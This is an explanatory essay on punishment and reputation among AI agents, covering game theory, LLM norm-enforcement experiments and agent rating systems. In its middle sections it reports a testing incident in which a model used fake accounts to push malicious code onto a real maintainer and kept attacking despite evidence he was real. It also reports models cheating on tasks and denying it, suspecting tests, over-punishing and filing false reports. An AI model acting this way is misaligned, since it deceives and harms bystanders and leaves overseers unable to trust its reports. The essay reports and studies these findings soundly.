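Without a gain in trust, the purchasing agent loses 1.3 by punishing, counting the risk of retaliation, and gains only 0.5. If another firm punishes the rival, the agent gains the 0.5 without that loss. An agent that behaves well but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good that such agents exploit. They add that even if punishing benefits the punisher, it can spread at first but will never become more than modestly common.

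Punishing can become worthwhile if punishers act together. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which agents first signal that they are willing to punish, and go ahead only if enough others have signaled too. Suppose the rival would ignore a penalty from one firm but would stop cheating if three firms pulled out, and that this would save each of the ten local firms 2. A lone punisher would lose 1 and achieve nothing. If exactly three firms have signaled, each of them gains 2 − 1 = 1 by going ahead, because the plan collapses if it backs out. The punishment happens even though the other seven firms gain more by staying out.

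Another solution is to punish the free riders as well. A firm that doesn't punish the rival is then punished itself, so it has a reason to join in.

### Rules that punishment can keep in place

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, found that punishment can sustain nearly any rule, including rules that help nobody, if people who fail to punish rule-breakers are punished too.

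Suppose twelve buyers in a town follow the rule "never pay a small supplier early". Each buyer loses 2 in goodwill by following it, and the rule benefits no one. If a buyer breaks it, each of the other eleven spends 1 to take 3 from that buyer, and they treat a failure to punish as another breach. A buyer that pays early therefore keeps 2 in goodwill but loses 33 to punishment. A buyer that doesn't punish saves 1 but risks losing about as much as the original offender. So everyone obeys, and nobody has to spend anything on punishment.

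This calculation doesn't include the good or harm the rule does. The rule "Always pay small suppliers on time" would be just as stable. So a purchasing agent that sees its neighbors punishing someone can't conclude that the one being punished did anything wrong.

In one thought experiment, one hundred prisoners each have a dial they can set from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of all the dials. Everyone wants it cooler, so turning down your own dial always helps you immediately. But the prisoners follow a rule. They set their dials to 99, and if anyone sets a dial lower than the rule requires, they all set theirs to 100 in the next round. They return to 99 after a round in which everyone complies.

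If one prisoner turns the dial down to 30, the average falls by 0.69 degrees to 98.31, but in the next round it rises to 100 instead of returning to 99. Obeying is therefore better for anyone whose discount factor is above 0.69. A prisoner who refuses to join the punishment, setting 30 while everyone else sets 100, cools that round by 0.7 degrees, but this counts as a new breach and keeps the next round at 100 instead of 99. With a discount factor above 0.7, no prisoner gains by departing from the rule after any history, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

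Game theorists call this general result a folk theorem. If players are patient enough, almost any average payoff the game can produce is possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the worst payoff the others could force on them. Here the others can hold a prisoner to 99.3 degrees by setting their own dials to 100, so 99 degrees, which is slightly better, meets this condition.

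The same theorem allows a comfortable 30 degrees and doesn't explain how anybody would arrive at 99, which is a serious weakness in the story as a prediction. The story also assumes that the prisoners never learn from surprises. A prisoner who sees a neighbor turn the dial down might reasonably expect more people to do the same, and so might stop enforcing the rule. But real communities inherit their rules from the past, and a newcomer that learns what to punish by copying others could end up enforcing a bad rule.

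### People who punish cooperators

Fehr and Fischbacher's students rarely punished anyone for cooperating, but people elsewhere often do. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports this from an experiment in which 1,120 students in 16 cities played the same game, in groups of four, for ten rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Players earned 32 tokens each if everyone contributed everything, but a player always earned more by keeping their own tokens, whatever the others did. After seeing the contributions, players could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another member.

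In some cities, such as Boston and Melbourne, players punished almost only low contributors. In others, including Muscat and Athens, they punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had about as harshly as people who had contributed less. When punishment was possible, cities' average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens. Where people punished cooperators more, penalties were also much less effective at getting low contributors to give more. *Anti-social Punishment*, an essay on the experiment, lists seven cities where the chance to punish made no difference to contributions: Minsk, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk, Muscat, Istanbul, Riyadh and Athens.

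Revenge may be one reason people punish cooperators. Players never learned who had punished them, but a low contributor could guess that it was probably a high contributor. Herrmann and colleagues found that people punished cooperators more after being punished themselves, and the pattern was clear in seven of the cities. A later reanalysis found the revenge explanation plausible in only two, Samara and Seoul, so the cause remains uncertain. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law.

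These punishers belonged to the group and had money at stake, so they were not third parties. The results still matter to an outsider because they show that the same penalty can discipline cheats in one place and start a feud in another. Before pulling out of the shipment, the purchasing agent should find out what happened to the last firm in town that punished someone. If others turned on that firm, h is far more than 0.3.

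### Language models as third parties

The purchasing agent is likely to run on a language model, and several experiments have put such models in the third party's position. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeated Jordan and colleagues' experiment with agents built on GPT-4o. One agent watched a player keep all of a $10 endowment, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Without further instructions, every agent punished. To get the variety seen in people, Cross and colleagues had to give each agent a persona with its own background and approach to fairness and profit.

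Among agents with personas, 64.8% punished when they knew a future partner would learn of it, and 48.9% when they knew it would stay private (N = 400). Partners sent punishers 9 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers, and punishers returned 10 points more than non-punishers did. But partners trusted punishers more only if a prompt first made them consider what kind of person they were dealing with.

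Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point drop to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment mostly to an inner commitment to fairness. The drop is good evidence that these agents responded to being watched. The private rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the personas and is a prediction about people that Cross and colleagues did not test on people. The offense was also ambiguous, since the first player was deciding whether to trust somebody with money and may have kept it out of caution rather than selfishness.

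In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and compared them with 54 people. The models' decisions to punish varied with how unequal the split was and how much it cost to punish.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, October 2025), a much larger study, found that models respond to both less finely than people do. It compared 4,068 agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with 1,017 people. Each saw one player divide 30 points with another, and could give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. All four models punished more often than people did, with odds about 12 times as high for o3-mini and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

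People punished more as the division became more unequal, but the models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and then stayed high. A divider who keeps 16 has taken 1 point more than an equal share, and the punishment destroys all 16. The models also gave less weight to cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two.

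The models punished more when Liu and colleagues asked them to rate their emotions before deciding. People did too, but the increase was larger for three of the four models. A designer who adds a line to the prompt asking the purchasing agent how it feels about a supplier's treatment of others could make it more punitive without meaning to.

Models can also punish the wrong party. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026), Teo reports results from Herrmann and colleagues' game played by six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. With the 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameter models, players who contributed more received more punishment. The 32 billion parameter model punished low contributors instead, and the other two sizes showed almost no pattern. Allowing punishment lowered final contributions slightly at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens,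 whereas Teo cites an increase of about 12 tokens among people.

Revenge doesn't explain this, because the models' punishments had almost no connection with the punishments they had received in the previous round. Teo calls the targeting of contributors unstable and treats it as a finding to replicate, since it changed direction with model size and shifted a lot with the wording of the prompt. The punishers were group members, as in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment. These results don't show that language models in general punish cooperators, but a designer shouldn't assume that a model given the power to punish will punish the right party.

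These tests are easy to repeat on newer models, and the 16–14 split is a good one to try first. An agent that would ruin a business partner over one point should not be free to decide on penalties.

### Harm, withdrawal or repair

Some writers on decision theory think that agents should never set out to hurt a wrongdoer. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* adopts Eliezer Yudkowsky's principle that an agent has gone wrong somewhere if it calculates how to make another agent worse off, unless it does so to avoid doing so. Agents should instead look for ways to repair the damage and prevent more of it. Making the wrongdoer pay for the repair also discourages wrongs, but the size of the damage limits the penalty, and the money goes to the victim. A third party can help by treating the unpaid debt as a reason to hold back in its own dealings with the wrongdoer.

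The purchasing agent's options look quite different on this view.

| What the agent does | Effect on the agent | Effect on the rival | Effect on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls out of a shipment | Loses 1 | Loses 3 | None |
| Stops doing the rival favors | Saves 1 per favor | Misses 3 per favor | None |
| Stops favors until the rival pays the supplier | Saves 1 per favor until then | Misses 3 per favor until then | Gets its 6 if the rival pays |
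| Pays the supplier early | Loses 1 | None | Gains 3 |

Pulling out of a shipment destroys 4 in total value, while paying the supplier early creates 2 for the same cost. Withholding favors until the rival pays puts pressure on it at no direct cost to the agent, and the rival can end the pressure by making the payment it should have made anyway. If the rival expects to need more than two favors, paying 6 costs it less than going without them.

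The folk theorem gives another argument against harm. If the worst that others can do to you is refuse to help, no equilibrium can give you an average payoff below 0. If they can also hurt you, much worse equilibria become possible. Agents who are patient enough can sustain mutual help without harm.

The argument is weaker when agents are impatient. In the turn-taking donation game from earlier, with a discount factor of 0.25, refusing is worth 0 and helping is worth −0.27, so a donor would refuse even if it meant losing future help. If somebody also took 3 from a refuser in the next round, refusing would be worth −0.75 and the donor would help. A threat to do harm can therefore sustain cooperation when a threat to withdraw help can't, provided somebody is willing to carry it out.

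Readers of *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* raised two other objections. The first is that some harm can't be repaired. The second is that wrongdoers who rarely get caught still profit if they have to repair only the harm that is discovered. Suppose the rival withholds 6 from each of many suppliers and is caught in one case out of four. If it repays 6 whenever it is caught, it still gains 4.5 per case on average. It would have to pay 24 each time it is caught to break even.

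The second objection shows that the rival should pay more than 6, but not that anyone should destroy its property. The extra 18 could go to the suppliers it cheated without getting caught, as far as anyone can find them. Harm for its own sake becomes relevant only when the wrongdoer can't or won't pay, and even then it may be enough to stop dealing with it. As a compromise, another reader proposed looking for ways to prevent a repeat, and accepting one that hurts the wrongdoer only if nothing better turns up. That seems right for an agent with ordinary commercial powers.

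### When to punish

Before acting against the rival, the purchasing agent needs to be sure that the rival did wrong. Suppose 5% of buyers cheat, and suppliers accuse 80% of the cheats and, through error or malice, 2% of the honest buyers. For every 1,000 buyers, there are 40 correct accusations and 19 false ones, so almost a third of the accused are innocent. If the agent asks the accusers for proof of delivery, and 95% of the genuine victims and 10% of the other accusers can produce it, only about 5% of the buyers it still suspects are innocent. AI agents can also accuse each other falsely, so a report from another agent needs the same check.

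Punishing a wrong can provoke retaliation and harm people who had no part in it. When the agent pulls out of a shared shipment to punish a rival, for example, every other firm in the shipment pays more for freight. If the rival loses far more than it took, it has a grievance of its own, and anyone who thinks the penalty excessive may take its side.

The agent should also consider how others will judge it for punishing. Observers who know about the unpaid invoice may approve, but those who don't will see only an agent that broke a freight arrangement, and image scorers will disapprove even if they know. The agent should therefore publish its reasons along with the penalty, if the supplier agrees. Its client will judge it too. A manufacturer that hired an agent to buy parts may not have agreed to spend money on justice for other firms, so the agent should ask first.

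The agent usually has less harmful options than punishment. It can ask the rival for its side of the story, report the case to the trading platform, pay the supplier early, or hold back favors until the rival settles the invoice. These are easier to undo than a penalty if the accusation turns out to be false. Punishment makes most sense when the agent has solid evidence of a serious wrong, these milder steps have failed or clearly would fail, and enough other firms will join in to change the rival's behavior.

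## Judge another agent by its record

The purchasing agent also has to choose whom to deal with. Suppose a freight company offers it a discount on a year of deliveries paid in advance, and the company's AI agent will run the contract. The purchasing agent has never dealt with this freight agent, but it can check how the freight agent has treated others, such as the small trucking firms it hires, which can't afford to sue over an unpaid bill.

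### What one fair act is worth

Suppose 80% of freight agents are reliable. Reliable ones treat a weak partner fairly 95% of the time, whether or not anyone is watching. Unreliable ones do so 60% of the time when they think someone is watching and 20% when they think nobody is. The purchasing agent finds one case where the freight agent could have underpaid a trucker but paid in full.

Out of 1,000 freight agents, 800 are reliable, and 760 of those would have paid in full. If the agents thought someone was watching, 120 of the 200 unreliable ones would also have paid in full, so the chance that this agent is reliable is 760/880, or 86%. If they thought nobody was watching, only 40 of the unreliable ones would have paid in full, so the chance is 760/800, or 95%. The same method works for an unfair act.

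| What the freight agent did | Chance it is reliable if it thought someone was watching | Chance it is reliable if it thought nobody was |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the trucker in full | 86% | 95% |
| Underpaid the trucker | 33% | 20% |

An observer learns more from what an agent does when it believes nobody will see. This can determine whether a purchasing agent should sign a contract with a freight agent. If the contract is worth 1 with a reliable freight agent and loses 9 with an unreliable one, the purchasing agent needs to be more than 90% sure that the freight agent is reliable. After one fair act in public, the expected value of signing is about −0.4. After one fair act that the freight agent thought was private, it is 0.5.

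More public acts can make up the difference, since three fair ones raise the chance to 94%. But that calculation treats an unreliable agent's acts as independent of each other, and some unreliable agents may be consistently careful in public. If half of them behave exactly like reliable agents whenever someone is watching, then 10% of all agents have excellent public records but can't be trusted in private. The purchasing agent can then be at most 0.8/0.9, or 89%, sure that another agent is reliable, however long its public record, so it should never sign based on public conduct alone.

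A fair act counts as evidence if the agent believed nobody was watching, even if somebody was. Truckers' own accounts and old payment logs that nobody had asked to see are good sources. If the purchasing agent can't tell what the freight agent believed, and considers both possibilities equally likely, one fair act raises the chance to 90.5%, which is barely enough.

This evidence becomes less useful once auditing is routine. Freight agents that expect future partners to read their logs will act as if someone is always watching. Their conduct will improve, but partners will learn less about them from it, as with the fine for slow payers.

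### How one model treated a bystander

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, saw how a model treated a third party during a hacking exercise. Several models had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. They had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. UK AISI's paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. No real-world harm resulted.

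UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times across several models and counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

Mythos 5 knew it was doing a hacking exercise, so it may have expected somebody to read the results, but it probably didn't expect them to judge how it treated bystanders. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 similar scenarios that UK AISI later simulated. The possibility that the exercise was a test of the model's conduct came up in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The maintainer's case is therefore closer to the private column of the table than to the public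 one.

The model also had the excuse that it took the maintainer for a character invented for the exercise. In August, UK AISI's researchers were still unsure when it had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the incident in simulation and found the excuse weak. For example, the model treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a planted target, although many real developers use them. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to carry on.

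Järviniemi and colleagues also gave the model up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more of this information, the model more often acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers added an explicit note not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

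A firm deciding whether to deal with an agent built on Mythos 5 shouldn't be much reassured that the model was mistaken about the maintainer. An agent that decides on poor evidence that a person in its way isn't real could decide the same about a supplier. The incident is weaker evidence of how the model treats its own clients, because Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably biased toward completing its assigned task.

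### Good behavior in a test

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the 100 scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
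| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have equally clean records, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles. It might attack more often where attacking is easier. Similarly, a freight agent that has never underpaid a trucker may have paid in full only because every trucker would have noticed and complained, so an auditor should check whether the agent ever had a real opportunity to cheat.

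Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether test awareness or better training explains the improvement.

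Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs. If all the runs are good evidence, its true rate of attack is very likely below about 1%. But if it suspected a test in nine runs out of ten (an invented figure), and those runs are no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, only 30 runs would count, and the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is a weaker reason to discount its bad conduct. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated, so its 32% rate of bad conduct may overstate how often it would misbehave in a real situation. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such conduct as important evidence. Agents can also mistake real situations for tests, as Mythos 5 did with the maintainer, and OpenAI has found models describing real work inside the company as a simulation in 0.76% of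 cases. In the freight example, one bad act by an agent that thinks it is being watched lowers the chance that it is reliable from 80% to 33%, which also supports counting such conduct as evidence.

The purchasing agent could test the freight agent itself, perhaps by inventing a small trucking firm and seeing whether the freight agent cheats it. This may not work for long if the freight agent can tell the test from real business. In an earlier study of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to.

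It is also not enough to ask the freight agent how it behaves. Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that five leading models all cheated on a set of hacking tasks, and that most denied it when asked. Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about the maintainer and attacked anyway.

The operator's own logs are better evidence, but searching them is hard even for the company that holds them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the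 same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An outside firm can't repeat such a search, so it must rely on what the operator chooses to disclose.

### Whose record it is

Even an accurate record is useful only if it belongs to the agent that will carry out the contract. An agent with a bad record can often start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem among internet users in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* and showed that a community can still cooperate if newcomers accept poor treatment at first. They also showed that no other arrangement does much better when names are free and people sometimes make mistakes.

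In the version of the donation game where both agents can help, two agents that help each other earn 2 each. If only one helps, it gets −1 and the other earns 3. If everyone trusts newcomers, a cheat can take help without giving it, change its name and do it again, earning 3 every round. If established agents instead let newcomers help them for one round without helping back, a cheat that keeps changing its name earns 3 in one round and −1 in the next, an average of 1. It does better to keep its name and help others, earning 2 a round. But every honest newcomer also gets −1 instead of 2 in its first round, because others can't tell it from a cheat with a new name.

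Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is to charge for a name, which lets others trust honest newcomers at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fee of more than 1.11 would deter the cheat in this example. However, the fee also keeps out some agents that would gain little from joining. The other alternative is to give each participant one free name that it can never replace.

When agents can easily change their names, an empty record is also evidence of unreliability. Suppose 80% of freight agents are reliable. Of these, 10% have no record because they are new, while half of the unreliable agents have no record because they have just changed their names. Then 8% of all agents are reliable with no record, and 10% are unreliable with no record. An agent without a record therefore has about a 44% chance of being reliable, compared with 80% for agents overall.

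If ten freight agents run on the same model with the same instructions, what one of them did is evidence about all ten. An operator can hide that they are copies by giving each its own name. Suppose each copy handles three public deals and treats its partner fairly 60% of the time. Any one copy has a 22% chance of being fair in all three deals, and there is a 91% chance that at least one of the ten will be. The operator can then retire the others and advertise that one. An auditor should therefore ask for the record of every agent the operator has run on the same model.

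New versions call for more caution about old records, good or bad. Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, although the difference between their names is tiny. One way to allow for this is to estimate the chance that a new version behaves like the old one, and otherwise treat it as a stranger. Suppose that chance is 70%, and 80% of strangers are reliable. If the old version was 95% likely to be reliable, the new one is

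0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.905

or 90.5% likely. If the old version was only 20% likely to be reliable, the new one is 38% likely.

Changing an agent's instructions can matter as much as changing its model. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built both well-behaved and badly behaved agents from a single language model. They made some of the bad agents by changing only the prompt, which told the agent to win at all costs, and others by training the model further on bad advice and insecure code. An observer who knew only the agents' base model could not have told the good ones from the bad.

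### When competitors write the record

Ye and Steinhardt used these agents to study what happens when competitors can report each other. They simulated three environments. In the first, agents advertised products on social media and competed for users' votes. In the second, pairs of chatbots competed to give the answer users preferred. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake whose stock could collapse if they overfished. Every environment had rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and half the agents were bad.

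At first, a single report removed an agent for the rest of the simulation. The agents with bad training broke the rules more often than the good ones and also filed false reports against their competitors without being trained or instructed to. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

It worked better in the fishing environment, where the agents with bad training mostly told the truth. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because a company that overfishes reduces everyone else's catch, so the others gain by reporting the real offenders. An advertiser, by contrast, gains from losing any competitor, honest or not. But the agents with aggressive prompts filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

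Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check each report before removing anyone. This helped in all twelve combinations of environment and type of bad agent. But false reporters lost nothing when the checker rejected a report, so they could file another in the next round. Removing agents whose reports were rejected discouraged false reports, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

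Their better solution was to keep a reliability score for every agent that files reports. If v is the number of its reports that the checker upheld and f the number it rejected, the score is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a score of two-thirds. When agents report someone, the system adds up the reporters' scores and runs a check only if the total reaches two-thirds. So one report from a new agent is enough to start a check, but an agent that has filed false reports needs somebody else to make the same complaint.

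An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. The final version, called EscRepVote, therefore gives rejected reports more weight than upheld ones, and makes each rejection cost more than the one before:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, an agent with ten upheld reports and one rejected report scores 0.75, compared with 0.86 under the simpler formula, so one mistake lowers its score only a little. An agent with ten upheld and ten rejected scores 0.07 instead of 0.52, which leaves it with almost no influence on the system.

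The best system caught the same share of bad agents as the original while wrongly removing half as many good ones. No system was best everywhere, but EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing failed reporters worked best in all three environments when the prompts openly told bad agents to abuse the reports, but with badly trained chatbots it did worse than removing agents at random. A platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it will face is safer with EscRepVote.

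These simulations don't include bad agents that try to fool the language model that checks the reports, and they treat agents as simply good or bad, which real agents aren't. Still, the results suggest that when the purchasing agent receives a complaint about the freight agent, it should look up how the accuser's earlier complaints turned out and consider whether the accuser would benefit even if the complaint were false. A rival freight company would benefit, while a trucker that wants more work from the freight agent has less reason to invent a complaint.

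### Ratings that fade

Complaints and praise also go out of date. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built Cairn, a rating service for AI agents, and describe it in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026). Agents use it to look up tools, data sources and other agents before dealing with them, and to rate them from 0 to 1 afterwards.

Cairn gives old ratings less and less weight. A rating counts half as much after three days, a quarter as much after six, and so on. Let n be the total weight of an agent's ratings, and g the sum of the ratings after weighting. Cairn calculates an average, μ, and a level of confidence, c, and combines them into a score:

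μ = (1 + g) / (2 + n)

c = n / (n + 3)

score = cμ + (1 − c)/2

An agent without ratings scores 0.5 with zero confidence, so users can tell it apart from an agent with many mixed ratings. One rating can't move the score far. The worst possible first rating lowers it only to 0.458.

Suppose one freight agent receives ten perfect ratings on the same day, another receives ten ratings of zero, and then neither receives any more.

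| Days since the ratings | Confidence | Score after ten perfect ratings | Score after ten ratings of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

After nine days, both agents look much like strangers. This makes sense for a data source that breaks and gets repaired, but less so for an agent's honesty, since a freight agent that cheated ten truckers has probably not reformed in nine days. In simulations, Chard and colleagues saw agents that had turned bad lose most of their business, return to a neutral score, and cheat again before Cairn detected it.

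*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a different design, which lowers confidence over time but keeps the average. This seems better suited to judging character, because a cheat that becomes inactive still has a bad average. But an agent that was honest last year also keeps its good average, even if its owner has since changed the model.

Cairn's ratings were accurate in simulations as long as most raters were honest. False zero ratings hurt almost no honest agents while the agents filing them were a clear minority. As those agents approached half of the raters, Cairn marked nearly all honest agents as bad.

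Using scores to choose partners can also make the scores less accurate. Chard and colleagues measured detection of bad agents with the F1 score, which is 1 when a system catches every bad agent and accuses nobody wrongly. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random, 0.94 when they favored partners with high scores, and 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone whose score was below 0.5. Once all the agents avoid one with a slightly low score, they stop gathering evidence that would show whether it is bad. The purchasing agent could avoid contributing to this problem by occasionally placing small orders with partners it doubts.

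Warnings were also harder to find than recommendations. In Cairn's live data on 218 tools and data sources, a search by task placed the right one among its first five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time when the right one had mostly bad ratings. An agent that finds no complaints in such a search shouldn't conclude that there are none.

Chard and colleagues also tested whether popularity could replace such ratings. They used a language model to judge three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The quality of an agent's comments was almost unrelated to its karma, the points other users had given it, with a correlation of 0.02. The agents with the worst comments had a median karma of 117, and those with the best had 116. Because the model judged only comments, this is little evidence of how the agents treat weaker partners,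 but it is a good reason not to take popularity among AI agents as a sign of quality.

### A registry whose identities are for sale

A public registry could help observers find an agent's record wherever it has worked. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls): one for agents' identities, one for ratings, and one for independent checks of their work. A validator might check a job by redoing it and comparing the results.

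Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification, in a version from later that year, identifies each agent by a numbered token. Clients rate the agent from 0 to 100 and can attach evidence, such as proof that they paid it. A client can revoke its rating, and anyone can respond to it, but nobody can delete the entries. Since any program can read the registry, a freight agent's ratings from one marketplace would be visible in another.

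The owner of an identity can sell it, and the ratings stay with it. The new owner could then put a different agent behind a good record. An owner can also edit the file that describes the agent without selling the identity. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that an agent's prompts don't guarantee the same results after a sale. The purchasing agent should therefore check when an identity last changed owners and give little weight to ratings from before then.

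Fake clients are a second weakness. Suppose a freight agent has ten genuine ratings that average 40. Its owner creates 90 fake clients that each rate it 100, and the average rises to 94. The specification acknowledges that such attacks are possible and leaves it to users and outside services to decide which raters to trust. If the purchasing agent counts only the ten clients it has reason to believe are real, the average is 40 again.

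A less obvious gap in the registry is that third parties may be unable to rate an agent. A client can post a rating only with an authorization signed by the agent's owner or operator, which the agent is supposed to give when it accepts a job. The freight agent's customers would get one, but the truckers it hires might not, and somebody like the software maintainer wouldn't. Without one, they could at most respond to a customer's rating. An agent could therefore treat its customers well and everyone else badly, and still have an excellent average rating.

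The standard has attracted some use. The programming library *erc8004*, on docs.rs, lists versions of the registries on 10 main networks and 8 test networks. *ERC-8004*, a page by RNWY, which sells a related service, reports that more than 24,000 agents were registered on Ethereum's main network in the first week. Registering is easy, so this number doesn't measure how many agents have real clients or honest ratings.

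### Dealing with an agent that has no good record

Proof of particular facts can sometimes take the place of a record. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a British research center announced in November 2026, is working on a case much like the purchasing agent's. A manufacturer's agent meets an unknown supplier's agent, which claims that its company is financially stable but won't share its accounts. CCTI wants to use cryptography to let the supplier prove the claim without revealing the figures behind it. The idea that this will lead agents to agree on more deals is still a hypothesis. Such a proof could also show that the freight company has the money to pay its truckers, but not that its agent will pay them when it could get away with paying less.

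The purchasing agent can also start with a small order. Suppose a one-month trial gains 0.1 if the freight agent is reliable and loses 0.3 if it isn't. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of reliability is above 75%, so the purchasing agent's initial estimate of 80% is enough. But the freight agent knows its new customer is watching, so good behavior during the trial raises that chance only to 86%, as any other fair act in public would, and the yearly contract requires 90%. If a trucker can also describe one time the freight agent paid in full with no reason to think anyone would find out, the chance rises to 97%.

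## Test whether AI agents respond to reputation

A good record helps the purchasing agent only if the agents it deals with act on that record. When those agents run on language models, a designer can test this experimentally before putting resources into reputation. The test has to show that an agent helps some partners more than others because of how those partners treated third parties. A high rate of cooperation isn't enough, because an agent that helps everybody gives buyers no reason to treat others well.

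Three sets of experiments address whether AI agents respond to reputation, and their results seem to conflict. Reputation led some models to cooperate almost fully in one set but raised cooperation only modestly in another.

### Ten generations of donors

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, December 2024) is the oldest of the three papers. Twelve agents each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, donors gave away as much as they liked, and each recipient got twice that amount. Agents alternated between roles and were paired so that a recipient could never repay its donor. The game lasted 12 rounds, but the agents didn't know that, so they couldn't reason backward from the last one. If every donor had given everything, the average agent would have finished with 30,720 units, because the doubling compounds.

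Each donor saw how much the recipient had given, as a share of its resources, when it was last a donor. The donor also saw what the agent on the receiving end of that turn had given on its own previous turn as donor, and so on, up to three rounds back. Each agent wrote a strategy before the game. Afterwards the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This went on for ten generations.

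Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, using the same model for every agent in a run. On average, the Claude agents became much more cooperative over the generations, the Gemini agents changed little and the GPT-4o agents became less cooperative.

Even with Claude, two of the five runs failed. In those two, first-generation donors gave 44% and 47% of their resources on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the runs that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs to start above some threshold of generosity. That may be right, but even if starting generosity didn't matter, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the two least generous populations were the two that failed.

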